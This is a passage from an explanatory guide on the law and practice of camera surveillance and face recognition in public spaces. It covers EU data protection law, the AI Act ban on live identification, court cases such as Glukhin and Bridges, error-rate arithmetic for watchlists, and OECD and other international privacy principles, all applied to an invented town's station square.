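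Scale is a more serious difficulty. Towns must currently pay somebody to watch each additional group of screens, which limits surveillance. Software removes much of that limit. A town that could afford to watch four cameras might now run 60, and each would look "private" by the supplier's reasoning. In its 2022 position, as quoted by ActuIA, CNIL warns against a disproportionate multiplication of such devices that would change people's relationship to public space.

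Technical controls can limit misuse, but not by themselves. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan for an independent recorder that would log every output leaving a city's analysis system, along with the operator's declared purpose. Auditors would make unannounced checks to compare the declarations with the outputs. The recorder would have no access to the footage and could not verify the declarations, so an operator who falsely claimed to be looking for a missing child would avoid detection unless an audit caught the lie. The system would also enforce whatever rules a city adopts, including discriminatory ones.

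Fujii does not treat survey approval as proof that people accept being tracked. In an earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlights, with notice to 2,218 households. Residents were positive, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone took another route. The invented town could measure this at the square by counting people by hand at the bus stop and on the surrounding streets, before and after switching on any software.

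If the town still wants the fight detector, it can write the privacy claim into the contract. The contract would keep the live screens dark until an alert, bar the software from storing tags or signatures, require the supplier to remove the search function, and give the supplier no right to train on the footage. If the supplier refuses these terms, it is not offering the privacy it claims.

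## Using face recognition and other biometric identification

Suppose the supplier offers the invented town another feature for an extra fee. The cameras on the station square would compare every face with a watchlist, the set of people the system looks for, and alert the operator to a match. This is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Software can also do this by gait or voice. European law restricts remote biometric identification more tightly than any other use of cameras in public places.

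### From a face to an alert

Matching takes four steps.

1. Detection: the software finds the faces in each frame and straightens and scales them.
2. Template: a neural network turns each face into a biometric template, a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.
3. Comparison: the software calculates how similar the new template is to each template on the watchlist.
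4. Threshold: if the highest score reaches a level the operator has set, the software raises an alert. If not, it should delete the new template at once.

An alert means that two faces look alike to the software. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a bulletin by barristers, uses the term "likely match". A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people on the list. No setting removes both kinds of error, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many strangers the police will stop for each wanted person they find.

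A longer list also makes false alerts more likely. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 3 million comparisons, a passer-by whose face it compares with 500 templates has about a 1 in 6,000 chance (500 ÷ 3,000,000) of setting off a false alert. With 1,000 templates, the chance doubles.

Verification checks that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face. Identification uses much the same technique, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it compares a person's data with those of many people in a database. The strictest rules concern identification, since the people on film have not claimed an identity and may not know that anyone is checking.

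### Why the software processes everyone

The software has to measure every passer-by's face to check whether that person is on the watchlist. If 20,000 people passed each day and the list had 500 people on it, the software would create 20,000 templates and make 10 million comparisons a day. If two of the passers-by were on the list, the other 19,998 templates would belong to people who were not on it.

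The EDPB gives the example of a hotel that wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests on arrival. The VIPs have given explicit consent, but the system also scans every other guest, so the hotel needs their consent as well. *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, calls this a strict reading because guests without a stored template remain unidentifiable. The EDPB's reading is still better for a watchlist, because the operator compares everyone's face with the list to decide whether an officer should step in.

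### Private operators and the town

Face recognition falls under the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. For a private operator, the realistic exceptions are explicit consent and a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

Consent can work where people can choose whether to take part, which they cannot do in a station square. The EDPB describes a concert hall that offers face recognition at the door. The hall must provide a separate entrance where staff scan tickets, and must place the cameras so that they do not capture people using that entrance.

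Shops that want to use face recognition to identify thieves need a law that allows it. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona used the technology to detect people whom courts had barred from its stores. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined it about €2.5 million, objecting that the system processed the faces of all its customers, including children, which a court order against one person did not justify.

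The town is in the same position, because a law that lets it install cameras for public order does not mention biometric templates. Unless a specific law allows face recognition, the town must decline the offer.

### Police and the Law Enforcement Directive

Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public.

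The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology*, finalised on 26 April 2023, interpret these conditions for lawmakers and police. Under the guidelines, a person who posts a holiday photograph makes the photograph public but not the biometric template that software could extract from it, so police cannot treat social media as an unrestricted source of biometric data. A national law that only repeats Article 10 is not an adequate legal basis. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* quotes the EDPB's requirement that the law indicate clearly enough the circumstances in which authorities may use such measures.

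According to the National Law Review, the guidelines have three annexes: a template for judging how severe the interference is, practical advice on buying and running a system, and hypothetical scenarios. A police force should complete the template before choosing a supplier, because a long watchlist or a busy location can make the interference disproportionate no matter how accurate the software is.

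### The ban on live identification

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
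- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes in Annex II, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

Annex II includes murder, rape, grievous bodily injury and armed robbery. On the square, police could not use live identification to look for bicycle thieves or for the attackers in most of the 48 assaults.

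Even for a permitted objective, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance and limit its duration, its area and the people sought. In an urgent case police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), register the system in the EU database and notify the market surveillance and data-protection authorities of each use. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a match.

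These conditions suit a two-day search for a particular abductor around a particular station, but they are hard to reconcile with software checking a list of 500 people every day until further notice.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will take them into account. "Real time" includes processing without significant delay, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a minor artificial delay. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that this particular prohibition covers only use. A supplier may therefore lawfully sell a product that the town may not lawfully use.

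The ban also does not cover uses outside law enforcement. A shop's own live identification system is high-risk under the AI Act but not banned by Article 5(1)(h), and Article 9 of the GDPR remains the main obstacle. But if a railway company ran a watchlist on behalf of the police, the use would count as law enforcement and the ban would apply.

### National laws that allow exceptions

The three exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing their police to use them. The law must set out how to request, grant and supervise authorisations, and specify which objectives and offences it covers. States may also pass stricter laws. They must notify the Commission of their rules within 30 days of adopting them, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish a list, so a planner has to check the national or regional police law.

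The German state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024. Frankfurt police began using live face recognition around the main station in July 2025, with a judge's approval, to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and terrorist suspects.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a minor offence and matches none of the three objectives, so whether the AI Act's ban on real-time identification applied depended on how quickly the police ran the comparison. Denmark is not bound by the Act's rules on police use of biometric identification, and Ireland is bound only in part, because both have opt-outs from EU cooperation in policing.

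### Searching recordings afterwards

After a crime, police can also compare a face in a recording with a database of known offenders. The AI Act calls this post-remote biometric identification and treats it as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 26(10) sets the conditions.

| | Live identification by police | Later search of recordings by police |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
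| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |
| National enabling law | Required by the AI Act | Not required by the AI Act, but the Law Enforcement Directive requires a legal basis |
| Authorisation | Before each use, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | Before the search or within 48 hours |
| Exempt from authorisation | Nothing | First identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence |
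| If the authority refuses | Stop and delete | Stop and delete |
| Offences | Annex II only | Any, but the search must have a link to a specific offence, threat or missing person |

*Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, sets out the exemption and adds that police must document every use in the case file and report to the authorities each year. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same 48-hour limit.

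Under Recital 95 of the Act, such searches must be targeted by person, place and period, must draw on a closed set of lawfully acquired footage, and must not be used to get around the ban on live use. These limits matter because a police force that checked every face in the previous day's footage against a watchlist each morning would learn nearly as much as one that did so live.

These rules are weaker because they start late and because systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, the Law Enforcement Directive and national law protect people who appear in recordings.

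This route is the most useful for the town. If an assault occurs at the taxi rank, the operator saves the clip, the police obtain it, and an investigator may compare the attacker's face with police records. The town does not need face recognition software, and nobody else on the square needs a template. The town should still forbid its supplier to extract faces from the footage. Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.

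### Glukhin v Russia

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester, holding a banner that said Kotov was facing prison. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin and collected recordings from the stations he had passed through. A week after the journey, they arrested him in the underground. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

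Glukhin alleged that police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from pictures and then to locate him in real time. He could not prove this because Russian law did not require police to record such use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the allegation in July 2023 because the government had offered no other explanation of how police had identified him so quickly.

The Court found that the Russian rules allowed biometric processing "in connection with the administration of justice" without limiting the situations in which police could use face recognition, the people they could look for or the purposes of its use. The rules also did not provide for authorisation, procedures for checking and storing the data, independent supervision or remedies.

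The Court strongly doubted the quality of the law but decided the case on necessity, holding that the processing was not necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin had endangered nobody and the offence was minor, while live face recognition was so intrusive that it needed the highest level of justification. The Court unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression and awarded him €9,800, plus costs. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the judgment matters mainly to the remaining member states.

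The Glukhin judgment does not rule out using face recognition against serious crime. It most clearly affects the technology's use against petty offences and protest. A state that used live recognition to find peaceful demonstrators would now have to show how its case differs from Glukhin's, which Hungary would find difficult.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police, which had tried to use face recognition openly and with rules. The force mounted cameras on vans, compared passing faces with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Bridges, who was not on any watchlist, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018.

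The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that result on three of his five grounds.

The first concerned whether the interference with private life was in accordance with the law. The court held that it was not, because the force's policies did not settle who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, which left individual officers too much discretion. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could include almost anyone.

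The impact assessment therefore failed, because the force had written it assuming that its use of the technology was lawful under Article 8.

The court's remaining criticism was that the force had never tried to find out, itself or through independent tests, whether the software made more mistakes with some groups. British public bodies must consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The court found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but held that this did not release the force from its duty. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. It rejected the argument that having an officer check each match was enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

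The court rejected Bridges's argument that the use of face recognition was disproportionate. It considered the impact on him negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned. It did not ban the technology, and police forces could resume using it once they had rewritten their policies.

### British courts and government since 2025

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, rewrote its policy. Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer youth worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the new version. In February 2024 face recognition software had matched Thompson near London Bridge to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

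The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to its summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the revised policy allows live recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in operations to protect events or infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment for each deployment. The court held that these limits corrected the faults found in Bridges. It rejected the complaint that "operational experience" was too vague a ground for choosing hotspots, reading the phrase as the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data.

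This victory was narrow because the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or invoke the equality duty, and the court refused expert reports on how effective the technology was and how much of London it could reach. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The policy dates from September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. LBC reported that both claimants said they would try to take the case further.

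Some official reviewers were less satisfied with the law than the court was. In *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), submitted to a government consultation that opened in December 2025, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed that the present framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and public cameras, called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026).

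On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police use of face recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would be allowed to use it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Independent testers would check the software for bias by age, sex and race, and shops would have their own code. The main difference from the EU's system is that the announcement does not require a judge to approve deployments. The government has already paid to triple the number of face recognition vans, before the law takes effect.

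Use is widening in other ways too. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the Metropolitan Police would put temporary fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes plans to use live facial recognition in administrative immigration enforcement, where the people sought need not be suspected of a crime. A campaigner for EU citizens in Britain warned that errors in immigration records could lead to people being stopped by mistake. Better software would not prevent these stops, because it would correctly match people who should never have been on a watchlist.

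### A watchlist of 500 on the square

Suppose police used face recognition all day to check people in the town's square against a list of 500. If two of the 20,000 people passing each day were on the list and the software found 90% of them, it would raise an average of 1.8 correct alerts a day. As with the fight detector, precision depends on how rare the event is and how often the software is wrong.

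| False matches | Listed people passing | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 faces | 2 a day | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 per 6,000 faces | 2 a day | 1.8 | 3.3 | 35% |
| 1 per 120,000 faces | 2 a day | 1.8 | 0.17 | 92% |
| 1 per 120,000 faces | 1 every ten days | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 1 per 6,000 faces | 1 every ten days | 0.09 | 3.3 | 3% |

At one false match per 6,000 faces, officers would face about 23 false alerts a week and 13 correct ones.

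Nobody knows before a deployment how many people on the watchlist will pass the cameras. If a police force fills its list with people from the whole country, few of them will appear in any one square, and precision will be lower even with software that performed well elsewhere. A short list of people with a known link to the place improves the odds by raising the share of real matches and reducing the number of comparisons that can go wrong.

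### What independent tests show

Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested the software used by the Metropolitan and South Wales police forces and published its results in 2023. At the recommended threshold, the software found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It gave one false match per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The false-match rate fell in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so a watchlist of 500 would give about one per 120,000. That is the basis for the third row of the table.

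The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at that threshold. At lower thresholds, the software made more false matches with Black people. A police force can therefore introduce a racial disparity just by lowering the threshold.

The results for searches of recordings were much worse. A laboratory report published in December 2025 covered the older software that police used to search their national image database. At one low threshold, searches returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office says the replacement software, available to forces from 2027, has proved highly accurate and without bias in independent tests, but its announcement gives no error rates.

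In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared face recognition algorithms from many suppliers. False match rates often differed by a factor of ten or more between demographic groups and were usually highest for African and East Asian faces, although the best algorithms showed far smaller gaps. The supplier and version of an algorithm therefore matter more than general claims about face recognition.

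Field results are better than laboratory results. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts among about 2,000 alerts. Eight of the ten concerned Black people. Ten is a small sample, but even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. The force counts a false alert only when someone confirms the mistake, so the true number may be higher.

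If one person in ten on the square belonged to a group that the software falsely matched ten times as often as everyone else, that group would receive 53% of the false alerts. The overall false-match rate would not show this difference, so the police should ask for results by group at the threshold they plan to use.

### Should Europe ban it altogether?

In June 2021 the EDPB and the EDPS called for a ban on automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait and voices, in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose. They argued that remote biometric identification "means the end of anonymity in those places". The Reclaim Your Face campaign, a coalition of civil-society groups, collected signatures for a ban the same year, and UN bodies have called for a moratorium. The EDPB repeated its call for a ban when it adopted the police guidelines, according to the EFDPO's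 *EDPB adopts final version of Guidelines on facial recognition technology* (2023).

The European Parliament backed a full ban on live biometric identification in June 2023, but accepted exceptions in negotiations with the member states that December. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes police use as one of the largest obstacles to agreement. Campaigners regard the law, with these exceptions, as permitting the practice.

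Police defend live facial recognition by citing the arrests it leads to. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, cameras scanned more than 470,000 people and police made 173 arrests, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the software to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, told AFP that policing will fail if criminals outpace it in technology. Supporters add that an officer makes the final decision and that the software deletes unmatched faces immediately.

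Supporters of a ban should admit that, without face recognition, some of the Croydon suspects might have stayed free to attack someone. But the arrest figures do not show how many of the 173 suspects the police would have found by visiting known addresses, or what the same officers would have achieved elsewhere. The crime figure is weaker evidence still, because it compares one area with itself a year earlier, without the control area that the better camera studies used. Police scanned about 2,700 people for each arrest, and 79 of the 86 people stopped at the carnival had been correctly matched but not arrested.

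In August 2026 eight organisations asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out of face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*). Big Brother Watch and others object that the software discriminates, that police are extending its use without specific legislation, and that the cameras may keep people away from protests. Better tests can answer the first objection, and a new law the second. The High Court partly answered the third by noting that Metropolitan Police policy requires officers to weigh any deterrent effect on lawful protest before each deployment, but this cannot reassure protesters who never learn of the officers' assessment.

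Supporters of a ban on face recognition weaken their case when they rest it on errors, because the errors are shrinking. Their argument about anonymity does not depend on errors, since software that never made a mistake would be the most effective way to find out who attended a meeting, a clinic or a mosque. Immediately deleting the data of people who don't match a watchlist protects only those whom nobody has yet put on it. Police can reply that a court order, a short watchlist and a fixed period prevent such uses, and that is a serious answer in a state with independent courts.

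The exceptions in the AI Act are defensible on that basis, more so for abductions and imminent attacks than for the general search for suspects. They also carry a greater risk than a ban that police use of face recognition will expand quickly. A parliament can repeal a ban as easily as it can add offences to a list, but installing cameras and software across a city takes years. Where police already have both, an amendment like Hungary's can take effect within weeks.

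## Checking a system against OECD and other international principles

European rules do not bind a city in Korea or Kenya that films its own streets. National law comes first there, and some countries outside Europe, such as Uruguay and Morocco, have also ratified Convention 108. Where there is little relevant law, systems are usually checked against the OECD Privacy Guidelines. The *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) describes them as the global minimum standard.

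Funders, exporters and buyers can use the same principles. A development bank that finances cameras in a country without a supervisory authority needs a standard to hold the borrower to. An exporter can lawfully sell face recognition that European police may not use live, because the AI Act's ban covers only use, so it needs its own standard for deciding which customers to accept. A buyer can ask competing suppliers the same questions, including where they store footage. Under paragraph 16 of the OECD Privacy Guidelines, a controller remains accountable for personal data wherever the data are held.

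### What the OECD has written about cameras

The OECD appears to have issued no recommendation on video surveillance, and its Privacy Guidelines do not mention cameras. The Guidelines cover any personal data that pose a risk to privacy and individual liberties, whatever the technology. The 1980 explanatory memorandum, reprinted with the revised Guidelines (OECD, 2013), excludes candid photography unless it is linked to the handling of personal data. The memorandum is concerned with collections of data organised for retrieval, decisions or research. A recorder that lets staff call up footage by camera and hour fits that description. Live pictures that nobody records may fall outside it, although the GDPR covers them.

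Other OECD documents are more relevant to video surveillance but set no rules for it. OECD's *Biometric-based Technologies* examines the benefits and limitations of these technologies and, according to EDRi's *Recommended reading* (2004), covers face recognition. OECD's *Smart city data governance* advises local governments to request consent for collecting data and to let people opt out, but a town cannot do either on an open square. Its advice to audit how long data are kept and whether staff respect the stated purpose is more useful to a camera operator.

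The OECD explains in its privacy notice for visitors that its own cameras support an access control system protecting people, premises and the organisation's assets. This stated purpose is more specific than "public safety" because the OECD names what the cameras protect, though not the types of incident it expects.

### The town's first plan under the eight principles

Paragraphs 7 to 14 of the Guidelines contain eight principles, which the OECD kept unchanged when it revised the rest in 2013. The table applies them to the invented town's first plan, in which 12 cameras film round the clock, footage is stored for 30 days, and the purpose is "public safety". "Incomplete" means that the plan does not address the point.

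| Principle (paragraph) | What the operator should do | First plan under the OECD text | First plan under European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation (7) | Limit collection; use lawful and fair means; where appropriate, ensure people's knowledge or consent | Incomplete: no signs | Fails: half the cameras match neither problem, and 18 hours of filming a day are unnecessary |
| Data quality (8) | Keep data relevant to the purpose and as accurate as it requires | Passes: almost any picture of the square is relevant to "public safety" | Fails: the town may collect only what it needs |
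| Purpose specification (9) | State the purpose by the time collection starts | Passes, narrowly | Fails: too vague |
| Use limitation (10) | Use data for other purposes only with consent or by authority of law | Passes: few uses fall outside "public safety" | Incomplete: no rules for reuse or for clips that go to the police |
| Security safeguards (11) | Protect data against loss, misuse and unauthorised access | Incomplete: no access rules | Incomplete: no access rules or log |
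| Openness (12) | Make it easy to find out what data exist, why, and who the controller is | Incomplete: no notice | Incomplete: no sign and no fuller information behind it |
| Individual participation (13) | Give access within a reasonable time; let people challenge data about them | Incomplete: no contact point | Incomplete: no contact point and no procedure for objections |
| Accountability (14) | Answer for compliance | Passes if the town accepts responsibility | Fails: no DPIA |

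The town could fix all four gaps in the OECD column with signs, a locked control room and a staffed mailbox, and still run 12 cameras day and night. The European rules would require it to use fewer cameras, run them for fewer hours and store footage for less time.

The difference comes mostly from the vague purpose. The OECD text ties both relevance and reuse to the stated purpose but does not say how specific that purpose must be. "Public safety" therefore satisfies paragraph 9 and makes paragraphs 8 (relevance) and 10 (reuse) easy to satisfy. Footage of the café terrace at noon is relevant to public safety, and pictures of a badly parked taxi arguably are too.

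Paragraph 7 can also be read more strictly. The 1980 memorandum states that it should lead lawmakers to end the indiscriminate collection of personal data. It lists several limits they might choose, including "possibly" collecting only the minimum that the purpose requires. A government that adopted that limit would come close to the European position, but it is free not to.

### Looser rules on storage, alternatives and assessment

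None of the eight principles limits how long an operator may keep footage. The drafting group, led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, recorded that opinions might differ on time limits and erasure. It found it hard to separate basic principles from "machinery" that each country should settle for itself. The memorandum adds only that erasing or anonymising data may be necessary once they no longer serve a purpose, "if it is practicable". With "public safety" as the purpose, the footage might always serve it. If the town extended storage from 30 days to a year, it would hold images of 7.3 million crossings without breaching the principles. The EDPB would expect reasons for keeping footage much longer than 72 hours.

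The Guidelines also do not require choosing the least intrusive means, so the town could put cameras at the bicycle racks without first trying better lighting or secure parking. The word "proportionate" occurs once, in paragraph 18, which limits the restrictions that governments may place on sending data abroad. It appears there because the OECD wanted to protect the flow of data between countries as well as privacy.

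Impact assessment is the third gap, although the OECD narrowed it in 2013. Paragraph 15 now calls for a privacy management programme with these elements:

- coverage of all personal data under the controller's control
- a design that fits the scale and sensitivity of the operation
- safeguards based on a privacy risk assessment
- a place in the controller's governance, with internal oversight
- plans for inquiries and incidents
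- updates after monitoring and periodic assessment

In its 2013 memorandum, the OECD notes that controllers "sometimes" assess the risk through a privacy impact assessment before a new programme starts. Unlike Article 35 of the GDPR, the memorandum does not list cases that always need an assessment. It also does not require anyone to consult an authority. A short internal review of the square's cameras could therefore be enough under the OECD principles.

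A DPIA for the square covers one system, while the OECD's programme covers all the personal data the town holds and must keep running after the DPIA is finished. A town with an excellent DPIA but nobody to check the mailbox would fall short of paragraph 15 and would also breach the GDPR, which contains similar general duties.

The OECD guidelines and the GDPR have similar requirements on several points. The OECD's explanatory memorandum says paragraph 7 is aimed partly at hidden recording devices and calls people's knowledge "the minimum requirement", so an operator who relies on the OECD text still needs signs. A controller remains responsible when a contractor runs the system. People can ask for the data about them and must get reasons if the controller refuses, although the memorandum leaves each country to decide how far people may have copies. The OECD text may be stricter on breaches,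 because a controller should tell the people concerned if a breach is likely to affect them adversely, whereas the GDPR requires this only when the risk to them is high.

### Exceptions, and police access to private footage

Paragraph 4 of the Guidelines allows exceptions for reasons that include national security and public policy, but governments should make as few as possible and make them known to the public. The drafters assumed that governments would limit exceptions to those "necessary in a democratic society", a phrase also used in the European Convention, but they left this condition out of the paragraph itself. They also thought that general knowledge of a file's existence was enough to meet the publicity requirement. A government could therefore satisfy the wording by publishing a decree that exempts police cameras. In the EU, the police must follow the Law Enforcement Directive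 instead.

Paragraph 10 has a similar weakness, because it allows any new use of footage that has the "authority of law". Under the GDPR, a law that permits a new use should also be necessary and proportionate.

In the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021), governments that follow the Guidelines said it was important and urgent to examine limits on state access to data held by companies. In December 2022, the OECD's member countries and the EU adopted a Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities, which covers access for law enforcement and national security. Its seven principles concern legal basis, legitimate aims, approval, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress.

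The Declaration matters when police want footage from shops around the square. It calls for stricter approval as the interference grows, so a permanent feed from every shop would need stricter approval than ten minutes of one shop's recordings. It does not cover the town's own cameras, because the town is a public body, or cameras that the police run. Its signatories say the principles describe their existing laws, so no member has to change anything.

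### The AI Principles and the fight detector

According to the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, 48 countries and the EU have signed up to the OECD's AI Principles. Under Principle 1.2, those who develop or use AI should respect human rights, including privacy and data protection. The 2024 revision added that they should have safeguards against use outside the intended purpose. Other principles cover transparency, safety and accountability, including people's ability to challenge a system's output.

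To use the software that would alert its operator to fights, the town would have to announce it under the principles, have a person check each alert, name someone responsible, and give anyone whom police stopped by mistake a way to complain. It could do all this with the original 12 cameras, even though more than 99% of the alerts would be false. The principles set no minimum precision and do not require the town to check whether the control room was missing assaults without the software.

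In a 2024 report, *AI, data governance and privacy*, the OECD compared the AI Principles with the privacy principles. It found that they have much in common, but that AI specialists and privacy specialists use words such as "fairness" and "transparency" differently. For example, a privacy officer may consider the fight detector transparent once a sign mentions it, while an engineer may use the word to mean that someone can explain why the detector flagged two people hugging. A buyer who writes "transparent" into a contract should specify the meaning.

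The OECD's 2025 study *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* analysed 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government and concluded that every one could pose risks if officials designed or ran it badly. The OECD generally advises governments to begin with uses that offer high benefit at low risk, and it places law enforcement among those that can combine high benefit with high risk. The study's chapter on law enforcement treats the police as high-risk users of AI who need to take particular care over how they obtain and apply data. Its chapter on safeguards recommends impact assessments and audits in proportion to the risk. A town that followed all this advice would do much of what European law requires, but the advice carries no penalties for a town that follows only part of it.

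### The UN, the privacy authorities and the Freedom Online Coalition

In September 2021 the UN human rights office called on states to suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the authorities can show that they comply with privacy standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. This is less than the permanent ban that the EDPB and the EDPS wanted, but it still places the burden of proof on the state, and good test results alone would not meet that burden.

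The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on face recognition in October 2022. Under the resolution, users should have a clear lawful basis, show that the use is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, protect human rights, and be transparent and accountable. It does not call for a halt. Of the three texts, it is the closest to the European tests, which is unsurprising because many European authorities are members of the assembly.

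Thirty-six governments produced the Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). They aim to prevent three practices, including the pairing of advanced video surveillance with AI to identify and monitor people persistently "without an appropriate legal basis". They limit data and storage time to what is relevant or necessary for a legitimate objective, which goes further than the OECD's eight principles. They are vaguer on proportionality, listing it among principles that governments "may" incorporate. They do not cover ordinary cameras in a public square.

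The coalition advises governments to test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it, and to include the human operators in the test. For the night cameras, this means testing in the dark with tired staff. It also says contracts with companies should require them to disclose breaches and report misuse, and should set penalties for misuse and schedules for deleting data.

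| Text | Ordinary recording on the square | Watchlist of 500 faces |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Privacy Guidelines | Covered by all eight principles | Covered, with no special rule for biometric data |
| OECD AI Principles | Not covered | Human rights, oversight and a way to challenge results |
| UN human rights office, 2021 | Not covered by the moratorium | Suspend until the authorities prove compliance |
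| Global Privacy Assembly, 2022 | Not covered | Prove necessity and proportionality |
| Freedom Online Coalition, 2023 | Not covered | Lawful and appropriate use, within limits on data and storage |

None of the five texts is binding. An operator outside Europe who wants a careful answer about the watchlist should begin with the Global Privacy Assembly, because the OECD texts on their own would allow the plan with safeguards.

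### Padden's critique of the OECD

Padden (2023) argues in *The transformation of surveillance in the digitalisation discourse of the OECD* that the OECD has grown more accepting of surveillance over fifty years. Padden searched 463 legal instruments, 12 studies from the 1970s, about 350 papers on the digital economy and eight publications on smart cities, then read a smaller set closely.

The older papers are wary of linking personal records. A 1971 study warned that someone could link hotel records to trace a guest's movements between hotels. Another argued that muddled, unconnected files were better than a single identity number, which would make it easier to compile dossiers on people. Padden finds that from the mid-1990s the OECD came to describe similar practices as tools for convenience, growth or public health. It began to treat practices it had once presented as incompatible with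 democracy as risks to manage. Padden worries that once a practice is seen only as a risk, policy debate turns to safeguards and leaves little room to refuse the practice altogether.

The formal standards do not show the same drift. The eight principles have the same wording as in 1980, and the 2013 revision added duties. The comparison is also uneven, because the passages expressing the most alarm come from exploratory studies, and some of them quote outsiders, such as a US law professor addressing the Senate. Padden chose texts that highlight changes. This is a reasonable way to trace an idea, but it cannot show how typical the texts are. A later example, a 2020 paper on countries that used camera footage and card records to trace Covid patients, may be describing the practice rather than recommending it. In its 2021 report on the Guidelines, the OECD acknowledged that pandemic monitoring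 had renewed attention to the effects of mass data collection on society.

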